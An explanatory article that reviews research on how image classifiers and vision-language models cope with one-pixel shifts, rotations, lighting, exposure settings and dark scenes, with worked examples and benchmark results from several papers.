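Rotating a picture inside a fixed frame cuts off its corners. To test whether the lost parts caused the errors, Engstrom and colleagues trained a network on pictures placed on a black canvas large enough to keep every part in view. Random rotations and shifts still lowered its accuracy from 73.60 to 46.59 percent, so cropping was not the reason.

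Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, moved each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures by one pixel, without searching for a harmful shift, and recorded how often a network's top answer changed. When they first shrank each picture until its shorter side measured 100 pixels and pasted it onto a black square of 224 by 224 pixels, the shift changed the top answer up to about 30 percent of the time, depending on the network. On ordinary crops, which resemble the pictures the networks learned from, five of the six networks changed their answer between 5 and 14 percent of the time.

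A changed answer isn't always a new error, since the first answer may already have been wrong. A tiny difference can also swap two names that have nearly equal probabilities. Azulay and Weiss therefore also measured how much the probability of the top name changed. For the same five networks, it moved by 3 to 9 percentage points on average on the small pictures, which is a lot for a change people can't see.

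Much larger training sets have not removed the problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested two widely used networks, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, the latter trained on two billion pictures with accompanying text. They cut a 224-pixel square out of a slightly larger picture and moved the square by one pixel, so that one line of pixels left the frame and another entered, as when a camera turns slightly. After such a random shift, DINOv2 gave the same label 97.6 percent of the time and OpenCLIP 94.4 percent, compared with 94.5 percent for the much older ResNet-50.

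The worst one-pixel shift changed the label for about 7 percent of pictures with DINOv2 and 15 percent with OpenCLIP. Shifman and Weiss also used each network to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. For about 40 percent of the test pictures, the figure given in the paper's abstract, at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed which picture came first. Among 1,300 photographs of golf balls, several may be almost equally similar to the test picture, so a small change inside the network can easily reorder them.

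### Why convolution does not prevent this

The networks in the two older studies are all convolutional. A convolutional layer moves a small grid of weights, known as a filter, across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the results. The weights are the same at every position, so if the picture moves one pixel to the right, the output does too. With C for the convolution and T for the shift,

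C(Tx) = T(Cx)

Mathematicians call this property equivariance. The output still shifts with the picture, but adding up all the output values at the end gives an invariant total, one that doesn't depend on their positions. Apart from effects at the edges, a network made only of such steps would give a picture and its shifted copy the same label, even if nothing in its training resembled that picture.

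Real networks also discard values. To save computation, many layers keep only every second value in each direction, a step known as subsampling. Suppose that a filter responds at one place in a row of six, and the layer keeps places 1, 3 and 5:

| | Original | Shifted one place right |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's output | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| Places 1, 3 and 5 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 |

The shift removes the response, so the total falls from 1 to 0. A shift by two places would have preserved it, because 0 0 0 0 1 0 gives 0 0 1, which is the same response one place along. After one such step, only shifts by an even number of pixels preserve the response exactly, and every further step reduces the share of shifts that do. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks that Azulay and Weiss tested, the combined factor is 60 in each direction, so only one in 3,600 shifts preserves the response exactly.

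Many responses cover more than one position, so they will weaken rather than vanish when the picture moves. Still, the damage seems to build up through the layers, as expected. Azulay and Weiss trained simple classifiers on the output of each network's intermediate layers. With early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the classifier's answer less than 5 percent of the time, and the rate rose with depth.

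DINOv2 is a vision transformer, a newer type of network that first cuts the picture into a grid of small squares. Shifting the picture by one pixel moves a line of pixels from each square into the next, so the network receives slightly different squares. As a picture slides sideways, DINOv2's confidence in the right answer rises and falls at regular intervals, which Shifman and Weiss attribute to this grid.

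The design explains why a network isn't invariant before training, but not why it fails to learn invariance. Standard ImageNet training uses random crops, so a network trains on the same photograph in many positions. Azulay and Weiss suspected that it learns invariance only for pictures like those in its training set. They compared each test picture with its ten closest matches in that set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's answer for the pictures with the closest matches, but it changed the answer nearly 30 percent of the time for those with the poorest matches, such as a dog far from the camera among several other objects. This difference appeared even though all the pictures were ordinary crops.

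### Making networks steadier under shifts

The classical remedy for subsampling is to blur first. Blurring spreads each response over its neighbours, so some of it survives whichever places the layer keeps. In the six-place example, let the blur add to twice each value the values on either side of it. Many networks then subtract a fixed amount and set negative results to zero, a standard operation called ReLU:

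| | Original | Shifted one place right |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0 1 2 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 2 1 0 |
| Places 1, 3 and 5 | 0 2 0 | 0 1 1 |
| After subtracting 1 and removing negatives | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 |

After the blur, both totals are 2, so the shift no longer matters. The last step brings back totals of 1 and 0, so the shift matters again. Azulay and Weiss use a similar example to explain why built-in blurring helps networks less than one might hope. When they tested such networks on shrunken pictures, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15 percent of the time.

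On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, a network with no subsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as a similar network with subsampling. But leaving out subsampling takes too much computation for pictures of normal size.

Other designs guarantee the same output after a cyclic shift, in which the pixels that leave on one side come back on the other. Cameras don't produce cyclic shifts, so Shifman and Weiss tested one of these designs, AFC, on realistic ones. The worst one-pixel shift changed the label of about 3 percent of pictures, compared with 7 percent for DINOv2, but AFC was about 9 points less accurate than DINOv2.

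Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy that needs no retraining. A program scores every crop of 140 by 140 pixels in the picture with a fixed formula and gives the network only the highest-scoring one. The formula only has to choose the same crop before and after the shift, even if that crop misses the object, and it does so unless the highest-scoring crop lies near the edge. For a 224-pixel picture, the versions shifted by one pixel together contain 87 × 87 crop positions, of which 83 × 83 appear in every version. If all positions are equally likely to score highest, the network gets the same crop every time for (83/87)², or 91 percent, of pictures.

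In practice, the label is even steadier, because two neighbouring crops usually get the same label. With this method, the worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for only about 1 percent of pictures, and accuracy fell by less than two points. But the guarantee weakens quickly as shifts get larger, and it covers only 42 percent of pictures for shifts of up to nine pixels.

### Making networks steadier under rotation

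Convolution gives no comparable help with rotation, because the filter slides across the picture but never turns. A three-by-three filter in which every row is −1, 2, −1 gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 when centred on a vertical line of ones against a background of zeros. After a quarter turn, the line is horizontal, and the same filter gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. Moving the output around can't turn the 0 back into a 6. The network needs another filter for horizontal lines, and whether it learns one depends on its training pictures.

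The obvious remedy, rotating and shifting the training pictures too, works well for handwritten digits. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a network on randomly rotated and shifted digits, the share it classified correctly at every angle and position rose from 26 to 96 percent. On ImageNet, the same kind of training raised accuracy on randomly altered pictures from 63.39 to 68.60 percent, but the share classified correctly at every angle and position rose only from 31.42 to 32.90 percent. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by ten points, to 65.96 percent. The network was now better at altered pictures than at unaltered ones, probably because it had trained almost entirely on altered ones.

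A slower version of the idea did better. For each training picture, the program tried ten random changes and trained the network on the one with the highest loss. Training took about six times as long, but worst-case accuracy rose to 52.76 percent, while accuracy on untouched pictures stayed at 76 percent. Engstrom and colleagues then had the network classify several slightly rotated and shifted copies of each picture and took the most common label. Together, the two methods reached 56 percent in the worst case, still about 20 points below the accuracy on untouched pictures.

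Engineers can also build the property into the network. Azulay and Weiss mention several such designs, including the group-equivariant networks that Taco Cohen and Max Welling proposed in 2016. These networks apply every filter in several orientations. With four copies of the filter above, each a quarter turn from the last, a vertical line gives 6, 0, 6 and 0, and a horizontal line gives 0, 6, 0 and 6. The values are the same in a different order, so their total doesn't change. The match is exact only for quarter turns, which map the grid of pixels onto itself. At other angles, the program has to estimate values between pixels.

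Such networks suit pictures that have no natural upright position, and researchers have used them for galaxies and aerial photographs. For other pictures, full invariance can cause mistakes. A network that ignored every rotation would confuse a 6 with a 9 and couldn't tell a left arrow from a right arrow. The limit of 30 degrees in the digit experiment avoids this problem. Azulay and Weiss add that built-in invariance may lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. Most of these have the sky at the top, and a network that ignores orientation can't use that.

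A last option is to leave the classifier unchanged and turn the picture upright first. The classifier can then still tell a 6 from a 9, as long as something else in the picture shows which way is up. This method also requires a program that can work out the orientation. Researchers have trained special networks for this since at least 2015, but general vision-language models are surprisingly bad at it.

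### Naming the orientation of a photograph

*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models on photographs of people, everyday scenes and landscapes. The researchers turned each photograph counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and asked the models to identify the rotation. The benchmark has 350 pictures in two sets, one of 300 and one of 50, and 25 pictures appear in both sets. The smaller set contains photographs whose orientation is less obvious, and three people answered the same questions about these. The researchers dropped the two pictures that most of the three got wrong, which can't have raised the human scores by much.

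The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 50-picture set. Guessing would give 25.

| Viewer | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96 | 38 | 48 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95 | 57 | 3 | 15 |

High scores on upright pictures don't by themselves show that a model can detect rotation, because a model that answered "0 degrees" to everything would get 100 percent on them. The small open model Molmo-7B did this and scored 0 on the rest. The larger commercial models clearly do more, since most of them also recognise upside-down pictures, but they can't reliably tell a clockwise quarter turn from an anticlockwise one.

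GPT-4o is the clearest example of this. On the 300-picture set, it was right for 99 percent of pictures at 0 degrees and 93 percent at 180, but only 69 percent at 90 and 19 percent at 270. When Niu and colleagues gave it only sideways pictures and asked which way they were turned, it answered "counter-clockwise" for 248 of the 300 turned counter-clockwise and 259 of the 300 turned clockwise, so its answer hardly depended on the picture. GPT-5 did much better on this simpler question, with 78 of 100 pictures right. Confusing the two directions therefore doesn't fully explain its low scores in the table. Niu and colleagues found that it also often mistakes sideways pictures for upright or upside-down ones.

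Extra information mostly shifted errors from one rotation to another. The researchers supplied captions, boxes around the objects, depth maps and lists of which objects were above or beside others. With such a list, GPT-4o's score rose from 19 to 33 percent at 270 degrees but fell from 69 to 55 percent at 90 degrees. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step raised its score from 63 to 88 percent at 90 degrees but lowered it from 19 to 3 percent at 270 degrees.

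Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) had a similar result. Niu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other photographs. Its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose from 5 to about 80 percent. At 90 and 270 degrees, accuracy rose and fell throughout training, and each gain at one angle came with a loss at the other.

Voting worked better. The program turns the picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, queries the model on each copy, subtracts the added turn from each answer and takes the most common result. For example, a model might identify upright and upside-down pictures correctly but label every sideways picture "90". The four copies always include one at each orientation, so the model would be right about three of them, and the vote would give the correct answer even for a picture at 270 degrees, which the model alone would always get wrong. With this method,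 GPT-4o scored between 80 and 88 percent at all four angles. However, the method takes four queries per picture and works only if the picture is at one of four known angles. When the researchers used arbitrary angles and asked for a number of degrees, GPT-4o was off by 61 degrees on average, compared with 90 for random guessing.

### Whether a model that misjudges orientation also misnames objects

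RotBench tests only whether a model can name a picture's orientation, and a model could fail at that and still recognise everything in the picture. A classifier perfectly invariant to rotation would give the same answer at every orientation, so you couldn't tell from its answers how the picture was turned.

Some evidence suggests that recognising an object and judging whether it has been rotated are separate abilities in current models. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. The models did better when asked whether the two pictures showed the same object. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted only 0.5 percent of photographs that were rotated copies, but because it answered "no" to nearly all of them, this result is a poor measure of what it can recognise.

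The strongest models did well on photographs. GPT-5.2 accepted 99 percent of the rotated copies and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85 percent, and neither accepted a false match. Scores fell when the pictures had less detail, with GPT-5.2 accepting 85 percent of rotated sketches and 70 percent of rotated handwritten characters from 50 scripts. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models rely on recognising what a picture shows rather than on comparing shapes. If so, GPT-5.2 must recognise most sideways and upside-down objects, at least from the seven common classes in the test. But a rotated photograph also keeps its colours and textures, which might be enough for a match. Familiarity doesn't fully explain the scores either, because GPT-5.2 accepted only 53 percent of rotated letters in Times New Roman, which must have been common in its training data.

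Other recent tests also concern orientation more than recognition. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), nine open models had trouble picking out the upside-down version of a picture from four candidates. *Rotated, but How Far?* reports a similar weakness in GPT-5.4 with objects turned in space.

A master's thesis, *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (Mithila, 2026), gives more direct evidence of misnaming. Mithila asked the model Gemma-3 to describe rotated copies of photographs. At some angles, it described an elderly man as an animal and replaced a herder and his horses with a different scene. These are case studies of a few pictures, so they show that such errors happen but not how often. Mithila also reports that fine-tuning another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on 24 examples made its descriptions fully consistent across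 angles. However, a model can learn to describe a few photographs consistently without becoming more consistent on others.

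## The same objects under different light

A change in light alters a picture's pixel values without moving the objects, whereas turning or shifting the picture moves those values to new places. Some changes in light are easy to undo, but others remove part of the picture before any network receives it.

### From light to pixel values

A camera sensor measures how much light reaches each pixel. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* that three settings control how bright the image is, and that each has a side effect. A slower shutter collects light for longer but blurs anything that moves. A wider aperture, the opening in the lens, admits more light but keeps less of the scene in focus. A higher ISO makes the sensor more sensitive but can add noise, which is random variation in the pixel values.

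Every pixel has a maximum value, and any light beyond that level gives the same reading. Photographers call this clipping. It turns the highlights on a shiny car into a plain white patch, and low sun can do the same to most of a road.

Dim light causes a different problem, which is noise. Light arrives as particles called photons, and the number reaching a pixel varies at random. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the typical variation is √N. That is 1 percent of the signal for 10,000 photons but 50 percent for 4. The camera's electronics add more noise, which can hide the weak signal in the dark.

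Light also has a colour and a direction. A yellowish lamp raises the red and green values relative to the blue ones, which gives the whole picture a colour cast. A lamp to one side throws shadows, whose edges can look like the edges of an object and move when the lamp moves.

### Lost and unfamiliar information

Suppose that four neighbouring pixels have the values 40, 80, 160 and 200, on a scale that rises in proportion to the light and ends at 255:

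| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 80 | 160 | 200 |
| Half the light | 20 | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| The same, multiplied by 2 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 200 |
| Twice the light | 80 | 160 | 255 | 255 |
| The same, divided by 2 | 40 | 80 | 128 | 128 |
| A hundredth of the light | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, multiplied by 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

Halving the light keeps the ratios between pixel values the same, so doubling the values restores the original. Dividing every picture by its average brightness also removes the difference, without requiring a measurement of how much light was lost. This change affects convolutional networks less than rotation does. The filter that gave 6 for a vertical line and 0 after a quarter turn still gives 3 at half the light.

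Doubling the light clips the two brightest pixels to the same maximum value, so any edge between them disappears and no later calculation can show which was brighter. Very dim light has a similar effect because pixel values are whole numbers. At a hundredth of the light, the third and fourth pixels round to the same value, and multiplying by 100 doesn't separate them again.

A mild colour cast is as easy to undo as a change in brightness, since it multiplies each of the three colours by its own constant. A shadow is harder to undo because it darkens only part of the picture. The detail inside it usually survives, but multiplying the whole picture by one constant can't correct the shadow or remove its edge. Training on more varied light can teach a network to handle unfamiliar pixel values but can't restore values missing from the image.

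### Altered files and new photographs

For years, researchers mostly tested the effect of light by altering picture files. The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. It consists of ImageNet pictures that a program has changed, for example by raising the brightness or by lowering the contrast, which moves the pixel values closer together. Such changes are easy to make and exactly repeatable, but the program starts from a picture that a camera has already exposed, so it can't show what the camera would have recorded in different light.

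Baek and colleagues therefore used a real camera. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on a television screen in a dark room, with two ceiling lamps either on or off. They photographed each picture five times on automatic and once at each manual setting. Half of the pictures had 64 manual settings, and the other half, kept for testing, had 27. The dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

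Researchers trained several copies of ResNet-50 further to see whether training for the digital test, ImageNet-C, helps with real photographs. A copy trained with the strong digital alterations DeepAugment and AugMix scored 57.4 percent on ImageNet-C, while a copy trained only with crops and flips scored 51.0 percent. On ImageNet-ES, the first copy scored 49.1 percent, slightly below the simpler copy's 49.6. Training on ImageNet-ES photographs raised accuracy on that test to 55.8 percent and hardly changed the ImageNet-C score. Part of that gain may come from learning the look of one screen and one camera, because the training and test photographs came from the same room.

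An off-the-shelf ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 61.4 percent on ImageNet-ES across all manual settings, compared with 50.2 percent for the plain version. But it was also trained on a much larger set of images, so the digital alterations may not explain the gain.

### Accuracy by light and camera setting

The plain ResNet-50 correctly classified 86.3 percent of the original pictures. With the lamps on, it correctly classified 79.0 percent of the photographs taken with the five best camera settings, 4.5 percent of those taken with the five worst and 34.4 percent of those taken on automatic. With the lamps off, the figures were 78.5, 6.2 and 30.0 percent.

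The lamps made little difference to these averages because a television produces its own light. Exposure rises about 160,000-fold from the darkest of the 27 combinations of settings to the brightest, so many of the photographs are far too dark or too bright. This makes the very low scores less surprising.

The low score on automatic exposure is harder to explain. Baek and colleagues conclude that automatic exposure suits human taste rather than models. Yet Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that at least half of the photographs in common datasets were taken on automatic, so it must usually suit classifiers well enough. The unusual scene may explain the score. A camera that balances its exposure over a whole dark room will overexpose a bright screen, and Baek and colleagues cropped the photographs to the screen only afterwards. The 34.4 percent score is therefore a poor guide to ordinary snapshots.

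The pictures in a second dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, are prints, which reflect light instead of emitting it. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, printed the 1,000 test pictures and photographed each print under six arrangements of two lamps, which differed in brightness and direction. They used the same 27 manual settings and five automatic shots, producing 192,000 photographs. They left out the arrangement with both lamps off because the prints came out black.

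Averaged over 12 classifiers, accuracy on automatic was 34.2 percent for the prints and 59.8 percent for the screen. Printing may account for some of the difference. The choice among the six lights mattered much less. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a CLIP classifier's accuracy under each light, which on automatic ranged only from 34.9 to 39.4 percent. Automatic exposure largely evens out differences in brightness, which would explain the narrow range.

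However, a print is flat, so a lamp to one side can't cast a shadow across the pictured object or put a highlight on it. Neither dataset tests these effects, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that photographing a screen may miss how light falls on solid things. Alcorn and colleagues lit 3D models in three ways, but in poses where the classifier nearly always misnamed them anyway.

### Choosing the photograph by confidence

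If the camera setting matters so much, a system could take several photographs and keep the one that suits the classifier best. Baek and colleagues built such a system in 2025 and called it Lens. It photographs the scene at each available setting, runs the classifier on every photograph and keeps the one with the highest confidence:

a* = argmax_a max_c p(c | x_a)

Here x_a is the photograph taken with setting a, and p(c | x_a) is the probability the classifier assigns to class c. Suppose the classifier classifies a dark photograph as "dog" with confidence 0.35, a medium one as "dog" with 0.80, and a bright one as "sheep" with 0.60. Lens keeps the medium photograph and outputs "dog". Lens needs no labels or further training.

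The table gives accuracy in percent. The best single setting is the one that worked best on average across all 12 classifiers and both datasets.

| Pictures and camera setting | ResNet-50 | OpenCLIP-h | DINOv2-g | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 86.0 | 94.9 | 94.7 | 90.7 |
| Screen, automatic | 32.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 | 59.8 |
| Screen, average of 27 manual settings | 50.4 | 77.6 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
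| Screen, best single setting | 49.5 | 87.1 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Screen, Lens | 78.6 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 85.6 |
| Prints, automatic | 17.6 | 45.5 | 62.8 | 34.2 |
| Prints, average of 27 manual settings | 12.0 | 29.3 | 35.3 | 21.4 |
| Prints, best single setting | 38.2 | 74.6 | 82.5 | 58.3 |
| Prints, Lens | 43.3 | 74.4 | 82.9 | 59.8 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 47.58 percent is a difference in percentage points, for DINOv2-g on the prints. The baseline is unrealistic because it is the average of all 27 manual settings, which is equivalent to a camera choosing a setting at random. Compared with automatic exposure, the same classifier gained 20.1 points, and the average gain over all 12 classifiers was about 26 points on both datasets.

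Much of this gain doesn't require choosing a new setting for every picture. On the prints, the best single setting came within 1.5 points of Lens on average. On the screen it was 12 points behind, but it was a compromise between two very different datasets. In the 2024 paper, Baek and colleagues picked the best fixed setting for each classifier on the screen alone. For all 11 classifiers that appear in both papers, that setting beat Lens's later result by 0.9 to 4.2 points. They used the test labels to find these settings, so a user would first have to calibrate the camera on labelled pictures. That may be the simpler solution for a fixed camera in steady light.

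Lens took 2.41 seconds to capture all 27 photographs, and a moving object could leave the frame in that time. Using only the 18 quickest settings reduced this to 0.16 seconds. With those settings, the small classifier EfficientNet-B0 was no less accurate on the screen, but its accuracy on the prints fell from 39.6 to 31.4 percent, presumably because the dimmer prints needed a slow shutter.

### When the most confident photograph is wrong

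In the dog example, a confidence of 0.90 for "sheep" would have made Lens keep the bright photograph and give the wrong answer. Baek and colleagues acknowledge this risk. For 77.3 percent of the prints, the average classifier named at least one of the 27 photographs correctly, but Lens was right for only 59.8 percent. Overconfidence may not explain the whole gap, since a classifier with 27 attempts will sometimes be right by luck.

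Im and colleagues compared the network's internal features for the photographs Lens chose with its features for ordinary ImageNet pictures. Many of the photographs that the network misnamed had unusual features, even though it classified them with high confidence, so the researchers selected photographs by how closely their features resembled the ordinary ones. When each method chose a single photograph, this raised accuracy from 65.05 to 65.33 percent on the prints and from 84.30 to 85.45 percent on the screen. Voting over five photographs helped more. Even when the five were chosen by confidence, accuracy reached 66.78 percent on the prints and 86.95 percent on the screen.

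They also tested whether digital changes could replace the extra photographs, using seven existing methods that compare several altered copies of one picture to improve a classifier's answer. Adding copies with different brightness and colour to automatic photographs raised accuracy by at most 0.05 of a point and lowered it by up to 8. Im and colleagues argue that light the sensor never measured often can't be recovered later. The result fits that explanation, but it doesn't show how much was lost, because random changes of brightness aren't designed to correct a particular photograph.

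The classifiers often did best on photographs that a person would not choose. Some of these looked so pale or dark that their content was hard to make out, while some of the worst-scoring photographs looked clear. This observation is based on example pictures, because neither of the two papers on ImageNet-ES tested how well people name the photographs. If it holds, the pale pictures retain more detail than they seem to. A network receives pixel values as numbers, so it can use a difference between 250 and 253 that nobody would notice on a display.

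### Questions about dark rooms

*DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on pictures of dark rooms. The pictures come from 3D scans of 52 homes, and a program wrote about 9,400 multiple-choice questions about them. The questions ask what kind of room it is, whether it suits a given purpose, whether a certain object is present, what colour something is and which object is closest.

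The researchers darkened each picture to five levels. Picture files don't store values in proportion to the light. They store roughly its 2.2th root, which leaves more of the 256 available values for dark tones. Halving the light n times therefore changes a stored value x to

x′ = x · 2^(−n/2.2)

At the mildest level, n is 2 and white falls from 255 to 136. At the darkest, n is 9 and white falls to 15, so each colour has at most 16 different values left. A second version of every picture also has simulated sensor noise. When the researchers compared this method with real pairs of bright and dark photographs, it reproduced their noise much better than darkening alone did.

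Accuracy fell for every model as the pictures got darker, and it fell further with noise. At the two darkest levels, many scores were between 30 and 35 percent, and guessing would give 33 percent. At the darkest level, some models did worse than GPT-4 did when given only the questions.

The researchers analysed the errors of one model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, at the darkest level. It missed 89 percent of the objects that were present but wrongly reported only 5 percent of those that were absent. On questions that could not be answered with "no", it overused a few answers. It answered "black" to 88 percent of the colour questions, though black was correct for 15 percent, and "living room" to 67 percent of the room questions, twice as often as it should have.

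Low-light enhancement programs use networks or formulas to brighten a picture before recognition, and are also meant to remove noise and restore contrast. Park and colleagues tested four of them and found that the benefit depended on the program and on how dark the picture was. DarkIR, which they examined most closely, raised accuracy at the two darkest levels and lowered it at the three milder ones. They suspect that such programs suit only certain degrees of darkness. A system could still benefit from one by applying it only below a certain brightness.

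No enhancement program can add information about a particular room that the dark picture doesn't contain. The gain at the darkest levels therefore suggests that some of the original failures came from unfamiliar pixel values rather than missing information. Accuracy after enhancement was still lower than in good light. The remaining failures may come from lost information, or a better enhancement program may be able to fix them.

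People don't necessarily do better in the dark. Park and colleagues darkened the pictures of another test, OpenEQA, in which viewers answer open questions about a tour through a home:

| Viewer | Normal light | Light halved 4 times | Light halved 7.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.1 | 74.2 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4o | 75.0 | 72.4 | 66.8 |

The scores are percentages, and a language model graded the answers. People scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o in normal light and 16 points lower in the darkest pictures. GPT-4o may owe part of its score to guessing what homes usually contain. The comparison also partly tests eyes and displays, because a person looking at a nearly black display can't see the small differences between dark values and might catch up if someone brightened the picture.

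### Finding a person at night

In *SynDORBench*, Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on a task closer to a security camera's. They rendered outdoor scenes by day and by night, with a person 5.4, 10.8 or 23 metres from the camera, and asked each model whether a person was visible. They also used a program to make a night-vision version of each night picture by brightening it, removing noise and raising the contrast.

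Accuracy can mislead in this test. Suppose that a person is visible in 90 of 100 pictures. A model answers "yes" to all 90 and also to 9 of the other 10, so it is right 91 times although it hardly ever says "no". The F1 score makes this habit visible. It combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. For "yes", precision is 90/99 and recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.95. For "no", precision is 1 but recall is 1/10, which gives an F1 of 0.18. Yee and colleagues report the average of the two F1 scores, which is 0.57 here.

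The table shows results in percent for six of the 18 systems, averaged over the three distances. YOLO11x is an object detector, and the others are vision-language models.

| System | Day, accuracy | Night, accuracy | Night, F1 | Night vision, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 99.5 | 78.8 | 70.8 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.8 | 78.7 | 70.7 | 67.2 |
| Gemma-3n-E2B | 99.5 | 77.0 | 69.1 | 77.5 |
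| GPT-4o-mini | 89.5 | 64.3 | 58.1 | 68.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100.0 | 86.3 | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| YOLO11x | 78.0 | 54.7 | 49.0 | 51.2 |

Gemma-3-4B had the highest accuracy at night but an F1 of only 52.4, much like the model in the example. Its nearly perfect daytime score may be partly due to the same tendency to answer "yes".

Yee and colleagues state that no model reached an F1 of 0.8 at night. That is true of the average scores, which peaked at 0.708, but Gemma-3n-E4B scored 0.812 at 23 metres. Night vision raised F1 for 16 of the 18 systems and lowered it for the other two, one of which was Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The open models all had at most 8 billion weights, so the results don't show how the largest models of 2026 would do.

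The labels limit what the night scores can show. Yee and colleagues counted a person as visible only if a human observer could make them out, so a picture with someone in it could be labelled "no". A model that found a person the observers had missed would be marked wrong, and GPT-4o's results in dark rooms suggest that this could happen.

People also judged only 2,000 of the pictures, and a program used their judgments to label the rest. Checked against the human labels, the program had an F1 of 83.6 percent. F1 is the same whichever set of labels is treated as correct, so an observer who always agreed with the human judges would score only about 84 against the program's labels. A threshold of 80 is therefore close to the highest score this test can measure.

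## Errors within the range of views and lights seen in training

Networks may fail on unusual poses and in dark rooms because their training pictures included too few such views and too little such light. If so, a network trained equally often on every view and light should not have this weakness. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*. The paper first appeared as *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting*, and a journal published the final version in 2025 as *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search*. The paper's adversarial examples come from moving only the virtual camera or the lamps, although the term usually refers to a picture that an attacker has altered.

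### A training set with every view

Madan and colleagues rendered 3D models of 11 kinds of object, including chairs, tables, knives and guitars. They used 40 models of each kind and made 1,000 pictures of each model, or 440,000 in total. Every object had the same plain surface and every picture had the same background, so the networks couldn't use either to identify the objects.

Ten numbers describe the camera, three each for its position, the point it looks at and the direction that counts as up, and one for the width of the lens's view. Each scene has one to four lamps, with eleven numbers per lamp for its position, aim, size and colour. A program drew each value uniformly at random from a fixed range. The camera stood between 0.5 and 8 units from the middle of the scene, in any direction and any way up, so upside-down chairs were as common as upright ones.

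The test pictures came from the same procedure as the training pictures, so there was no distribution shift. Even so, the convolutional networks named only 75 to 82 percent of them correctly, and the transformers only 58 to 64 percent. Guessing would give 9 percent. On 110 objects that were not in the training set, the convolutional networks scored 70 to 74 percent and the transformers 59 to 65, so unfamiliar shapes were not the main difficulty. The transformers may have scored low partly because they had too little data, since Madan and colleagues note that they need millions of pictures.

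When the researchers plotted the camera values of the misnamed pictures, they saw no cluster of errors. Upside-down views, which are hard for networks trained on web photographs, were no harder than others once they were common in training. This fits Alcorn and colleagues' explanation for their overturned buses. But errors were still not rare with the balanced training set.

### Searching for an error near a correct answer

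Madan and colleagues then asked how far a correctly named picture is from one that the network gets wrong. Their method, CMA-Search, starts from the camera values of a correctly named picture and generates a batch of random variations. It renders a picture from each variation and runs the network on it. The search succeeds and stops if the network misnames any of these pictures.

Otherwise, the program picks the variations that gave the correct class the lowest probability. It centres the next batch on them and widens the spread in directions that seem to lower that probability. It repeats this for up to 15 rounds and accepts only values within the training range. The search over light works the same way.

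All figures in the table are percentages. "Errors found" is the share of correctly named starting pictures from which the search reached an error, and "change" is the average size of the change that caused the error.

| Network | Accuracy, seen objects | Camera: errors found | Camera: change | Light: errors found | Light: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75 | 71 | 1.83 | 42 | 6.52 |
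| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76 | 58 | 1.79 | 36 | 5.36 |
| Anti-aliased network | 82 | 45 | 2.32 | 40 | 7.03 |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80 | 53 | 2.22 | 25 | 6.72 |
| ViT (transformer) | 58 | 85 | 1.34 | 65 | 4.63 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 63 | 85 | 1.27 | 51 | 4.54 |
| DeiT, distilled | 64 | 86 | 1.22 | 55 | 4.49 |

Each rate comes from 20 starting pictures, with the measurement repeated ten times. Even if all 200 pictures were different, the 71 percent would be uncertain by about 6 points either way. The gap between ResNet-18 and the transformers is larger than that, but the differences between 36, 40 and 42 percent for light could easily be due to chance. The rates for light also changed between versions of the paper. The first version gave a light rate of 33 percent for ResNet-18, while its camera rate was 71 percent in both versions.

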